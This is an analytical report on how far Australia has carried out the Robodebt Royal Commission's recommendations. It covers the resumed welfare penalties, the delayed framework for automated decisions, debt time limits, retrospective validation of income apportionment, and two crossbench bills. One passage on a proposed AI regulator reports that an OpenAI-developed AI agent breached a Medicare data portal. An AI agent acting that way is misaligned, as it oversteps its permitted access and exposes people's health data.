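The second row shows how little effect a recommendation can have. The Digital Protections Framework is a set of binding rules meant to ensure that online employment services treat job seekers fairly, and the secretary of DEWR has had a legal duty to make it since 2022. The department worked on a draft but set it aside after Holmes reported, to wait for the government's wider framework on automated decisions. The promise of that wider framework, made in response to Robodebt, therefore helped to delay a protection that parliament had already required. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the rules and amended them later. More than a year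 after accepting his recommendation, DEWR had still not issued them.

### The return of some penalties

On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two parts of the compliance framework. It can again cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect with their employment service within four weeks of being told to, and suspend the payments of people who refuse a suitable job. In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, Brookes (2026) counts these among the country's most severe automated welfare penalties. The resumed penalties do not include the cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful, so DEWR did not go against his first recommendation.

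Simon Duggan, the secretary of DEWR, argued that the department has a responsibility to run the system parliament enacted, and to run it lawfully. He said he would resume each provision only when satisfied that both the decision-making and the computer system complied with the law. The two October provisions required changes to the system, better guidance for staff and further testing. The other penalties will take longer because the government has promised to involve human decision-makers. The Point (2026) reported that the government had set aside $44 million, mostly for those staff but also for system repairs and some compensation.

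Five advocacy groups objected, all members of DEWR's reference group on the framework. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they said that the department had not shown how it would prevent further unlawful decisions, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on the phone line for help with unfair penalties. Better software was unlikely to satisfy the groups, because they oppose all compulsory activities and want the government to abolish the framework.

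But some of their objections do not depend on that position. The Australian Council of Social Service pointed out that the Digital Protections Framework was still not in place, and DEWR's own account confirms this. The groups also said that more than 80,000 payments had been cancelled in a single year under the rules that were returning, far more than the 964 people in the Ombudsman's reports. DEWR had paused the four-week cancellations in September 2024, the month it found that the system was giving people two days too few to reconnect.

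Economic Justice Australia estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman said he was aware of concerns about the four-week rule, but his two reports focused on cancellations for repeated failures. DEWR's legal review examined whether decisions under the framework were lawful. The department has now brought back the four-week rule, but the Ombudsman has not published a finding on it.

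## Legislation on automated decisions and old welfare debts

Parliament gave the Ombudsman new powers within 15 months of the government's response. Progress has been much slower on three of Holmes's recommendations that relate more closely to what Robodebt did: a legal framework for automated decisions (17.1), a body to monitor and audit them (17.2), and a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts (18.2). The government accepted the first two in full and the third in principle, but it does not appear to have introduced a bill for any of them by late 2026.

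### The framework for automated decisions

The Commission asked the government to consider one set of legal rules for automation throughout government services. Under these rules, people affected by an automated decision should have a clear path to review. Departments should say on their websites that they use automation and explain in plain language how it works. They should also make their business rules (the instructions a system follows) and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

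The last element, releasing rules and algorithms, might have exposed Robodebt early. An expert who saw the instruction to divide a year's income evenly among fortnights could have spotted the flaw without examining any debts. The government's reply, as the Australian Government summarised it in November 2024, was vaguer than Holmes's recommendation. The government undertook to consider transparency that would "enable independent scrutiny" but did not mention releasing rules or algorithms.

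The Attorney-General's Department took on the framework for automated decisions after a government consultation on AI in September 2024, according to *Automated Decision-Making*, a submission to the department. Kate Chaney, an independent MP who has since proposed her own framework, writes in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that the department finished its public consultation in January 2025. In a March 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) said the department was still developing the framework.

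In that reply, the government said the framework would be "technology-neutral", so it would cover systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use AI. This matters because Robodebt needed only simple arithmetic. The government also wanted to create an "enabling environment" for automation and make safeguards more consistent across laws. It did not say what the safeguards would be, or whether agencies would have to publish their rules.

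In July 2026 six ministers listed the framework among AI safety priorities. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* promised only to "develop a framework", which the government had already promised in 2023, but iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* made it sound like a new step. Kate Chaney's *Chaney dubious about 'devil in the AI detail'* (2026) pointed out that the ministers gave no date.

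In September a spokesperson for the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable" (Kate Chaney, *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care*, 2026). The public consultation had closed 20 months earlier. A framework for every federal agency is hard to design, and the department also has to fit it around planned changes to privacy and AI law. But agencies have automated more decisions in the meantime.

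From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use to make them. This partly meets Holmes's second element, but people cannot learn from a general privacy policy that a computer made a particular decision about them, or why. The government is considering a right to request that explanation as part of the wider framework.

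### What agencies can do in the meantime

In 2025, Australia still had no dedicated law on automated government decisions. AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025), a discussion by public law scholars, argued for legislative safeguards. It also called for attention to how agencies design their systems, since legal rules have little effect if the software cannot apply them, as the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments showed.

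Chaney says existing rules have large gaps. The Ombudsman has published a guide to automated decisions since 2007, but agencies can ignore it. The government's mandatory policy on responsible AI requires impact assessments and accountable officials, but it does not cover systems that only apply fixed rules, which Chaney says are the majority. According to findings reported with her bill, at least 23 agencies were automating decisions, and only four disclosed this on their websites.

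In aged care, for example, a computer program determined how much support older people received for most of a year. A human assessor examined each person and entered the results, but could not change the program's answer. People could seek a review, which could take up to 90 days, but the reviewer could only reassess them and run the program again, so a review could not correct a mistake in the program itself.

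The government eventually agreed to a change after complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and pressure from the Senate. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney objects that the change applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect", and only in aged care. Chaney is promoting her own bill, but a correction to one program does not protect people who depend on another.

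The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, is also moving toward more automation. In June 2026 UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, warned that a government bill would let computers make even discretionary decisions and would remove many of the protections that apply when a person decides. In *Robodebt encore?*, Weisenberger (2026) reported in August that the bill had passed amid denials about automation. Parliament has therefore allowed more automation in a major program before seeing the general safeguards that the government promised after Robodebt.

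### A body to monitor and audit the systems

In Recommendation 17.2, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to audit automated decision-making. The audits would cover technical aspects, fairness, bias and whether people could use the systems. The government accepted this but promised only to consider it, and as of late 2026 it does not appear to have chosen a body. In its March 2026 statement, the government said the framework would respond to both recommendations but did not say who would do the auditing.

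Several bodies already do related work. The Ombudsman can investigate an automated decision, and did so effectively in the job seekers' case, but that is different from regularly auditing systems across government. The AI Safety Institute tests advanced AI models and advises ministers and agencies, but the government has said the institute "will not be a regulator". In June 2026 the government also announced an AI Review Committee of experts from across government. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) describes the committee as helping the public service use AI while managing its risks. The committee might give useful advice, but it would be less independent than the Ombudsman because its members come from government.

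The AI safety regulator that the government proposed in November 2026 is unlikely to fill the gap. The proposal came after an AI agent developed by OpenAI, an American company, breached a Medicare data portal. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise AI companies that break safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Nothing in these powers suggests that the regulator could examine how Services Australia calculates a debt, and a program like Robodebt might not involve an AI company at all.

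### The six-year limit on debt recovery

Before 2016 the government generally had six years to begin proceedings to recover a welfare debt. Parliament then removed the limit, and section 1234B of the Social Security Act now lets the government pursue these debts at any time. Holmes wanted parliament to repeal that section and restore the six-year limit. She saw no reason to treat current and former welfare recipients differently from other debtors.

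The loss of evidence over time is also a practical argument for a limit. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* recounts the Commission's findings that Centrelink sent important letters to old addresses and made people prove what they had earned years before. Andrew Wilkie, an independent MP from Tasmania, writes in *Centrelink's forever debts must end* (2025) that even the tax office requires people to keep evidence for only five years.

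A six-year limit would have restricted how long the government could wait before trying to collect a debt, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, which mostly relied on income figures no more than five years old.

In 2023, ministers said in the joint release from the Department of Social Services that they would consider wider reform, including "appropriate statutory limitation periods for the raising and recovery" of debts. This was a reasonable ground for not accepting Holmes's wording immediately, because her recommendation covered only recovery. A limit on raising debts could also stop an agency from using very old income to create a new debt. Three years later, however, the government had not proposed either limit.

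The CPSU's *Government response Robodebt Royal Commission Report* listed the time limit among the recommendations accepted only in principle, and said work to rebuild Services Australia would continue. In July 2025, ACOSS called the limit "a key recommendation that remains unaddressed". It gave the government credit for the advocates' channel and the Ombudsman's stronger powers.

ACOSS also objected that Services Australia keeps recovering a debt by default while reviewing it. A person can ask for a pause, but has to know that this is possible. Holmes had wanted staff to pause recovery, so the agency puts the burden of arranging it on the wrong person. Internal reviews can take many months, so someone who eventually wins may already have repaid much of a debt they never owed.

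### The 2025 law on income apportionment

In 2025 parliament changed the law on old debts, mainly to protect past calculations from legal challenge. The debts came from income apportionment, a method Centrelink used before December 2020 for people who worked while receiving benefits.

Apportionment is easy to confuse with Robodebt's income averaging because both spread income evenly over time. Apportionment spread the amount on a payslip over the days in that pay period, while averaging used a tax office figure that often covered a whole year. Centrelink apportioned income because employers' pay periods often did not match its own fortnights, and the law at the time counted income in the fortnight when a person earned it.

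Suppose a payslip shows $1,400 for two weeks, with the first week in one Centrelink fortnight and the second in the next. Apportionment puts $700 in each fortnight. If the person did all the work in the first week, the correct figures are $1,400 and $0. The method can therefore produce a false overpayment in one fortnight and hide a real one in the other. The likely error is much smaller than with averaging, because the income is real and stays close to when the person earned it. But the legal problem is similar, since an even spread does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

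Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* calls apportionment unlawful and explains how a bill with "Technical Changes" in its title dealt with it. The first part of the bill validated the method retrospectively, so past calculations count as lawful even though they had no legal basis when officials made them. It also set out methods for apportioning employment income. Other parts provided for debt waivers and for an Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme with its own funding. An unrelated part allowed the government to stop payments to people with outstanding arrest warrants for serious offences.

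The arguments for validation are mainly practical. Recalculating old debts correctly would require payslips or rosters that many people no longer have, and even those might not show what a person earned each day. Some people would be found to owe more. Waivers and a resolution scheme can help people without reopening every calculation. It would also be wrong to treat every apportioned debt as if the person had owed nothing.

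The objection is that the government changed the law in its own favour after breaking it, which a recipient who misreported income cannot do. Deanna Amato could challenge her Robodebt debt because averaging did not satisfy the law. A person with an apportioned debt can no longer make the same kind of argument once parliament has declared the method valid. If agencies come to expect retrospective validation, they also have less reason to check that a method is lawful before using it. The practical difficulties justify a simple form of compensation, but they are a weaker reason for taking away the legal argument as well.

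The bill also gave the government an opportunity to restore the six-year limit. Andrew Wilkie moved amendments to restore it, so that Centrelink could not suddenly demand money for payments people had received more than six years earlier. The limit does not appear to have returned. A lack of parliamentary time is an unconvincing explanation, because the government was already changing the law on old debts.

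### Two bills from the crossbench

Wilkie had also introduced a broader bill on 25 August 2025, seconded by another independent, Helen Haines. He said the country had yet to see "any meaningful legislative change" after the Royal Commission. He overlooked the Ombudsman's new powers, which had taken effect six months earlier, but his criticism is fair on automated decisions and debt recovery.

The Greens' *Greens and crossbench join in parliament push to honor Robodebt Royal Commission* says Economic Justice Australia helped draft the bill. The Greens presented the bill as a way to carry out outstanding recommendations, including the six-year limit and a duty of care towards recipients. ACOSS had called for both a month earlier.

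Chaney's bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, focuses on automation. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says it would implement recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament, the bill would prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, and require them to assess the risks before automating significant decisions.

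| Subject | Wilkie's bill, 2025 | Chaney's bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Social security, family assistance and student assistance | Federal departments and agencies generally |
| Human involvement | A check before a debt above $2,000, or a decision that cancels a payment, takes effect | Human oversight, and a power to override the system, for high-risk decisions |
| Notice | Tell people if automation led to their debt | Tell people about automated decisions and explain them |
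| Review and audit | Human oversight of automated processes | A fast right to review for individuals; audits by the Ombudsman |
| Public information | No public register among the main measures | A public register of automated systems |
| Duty to recipients | Put their needs first when designing and running the system | No equivalent general duty |
| Old debts | Six-year limit on recovery | No time limit |

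The Australia Institute's *The independent member for Indi, Helen Haines, seconds Andrew Wilkie's bill* (2025) sets out the $2,000 threshold. The threshold would focus staff time on larger debts but would probably miss many mistakes, because the average debt that Services Australia raised in 2024–25 was only about $1,700, and Robodebt did much of its damage by repeating the same error in many debts. Chaney's requirement to assess a system before using it might catch that kind of error with less work. But a power to override a computer is useful only if an official has the time and information to notice when it is wrong. The two bills would work better together than either would alone.

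Neither bill fully settles how much outsiders should see. Chaney's policy paper proposed publishing test results and the weights a system gives different factors, which would come close to Holmes's third element. It allowed exceptions, to be kept to a minimum, for commercial secrets and for details that might help people cheat. Agencies would have an incentive to use these exceptions for any system that might embarrass them.

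Chaney also surveyed her electorate, Curtin in Perth, and received 761 responses. More than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80 per cent supported mandatory legal rules. The survey is weak evidence of national opinion because people who answer an MP's survey are not a representative sample of Australians. Support from Council on the Ageing Australia and the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations carries more weight because both represent people the new systems affect directly.

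The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Responding to Robodebt) Bill 2025* (2025) page still listed Wilkie's bill as before the House of Representatives in April 2026. Chaney's bill was also before the House in late November, with no recorded vote. The government is unlikely to support it because it says it is developing its own safeguards. Chaney first asked Rowland's office about those safeguards well before she introduced her bill, and she held up a copy of the bill in parliament to show that they could be written.
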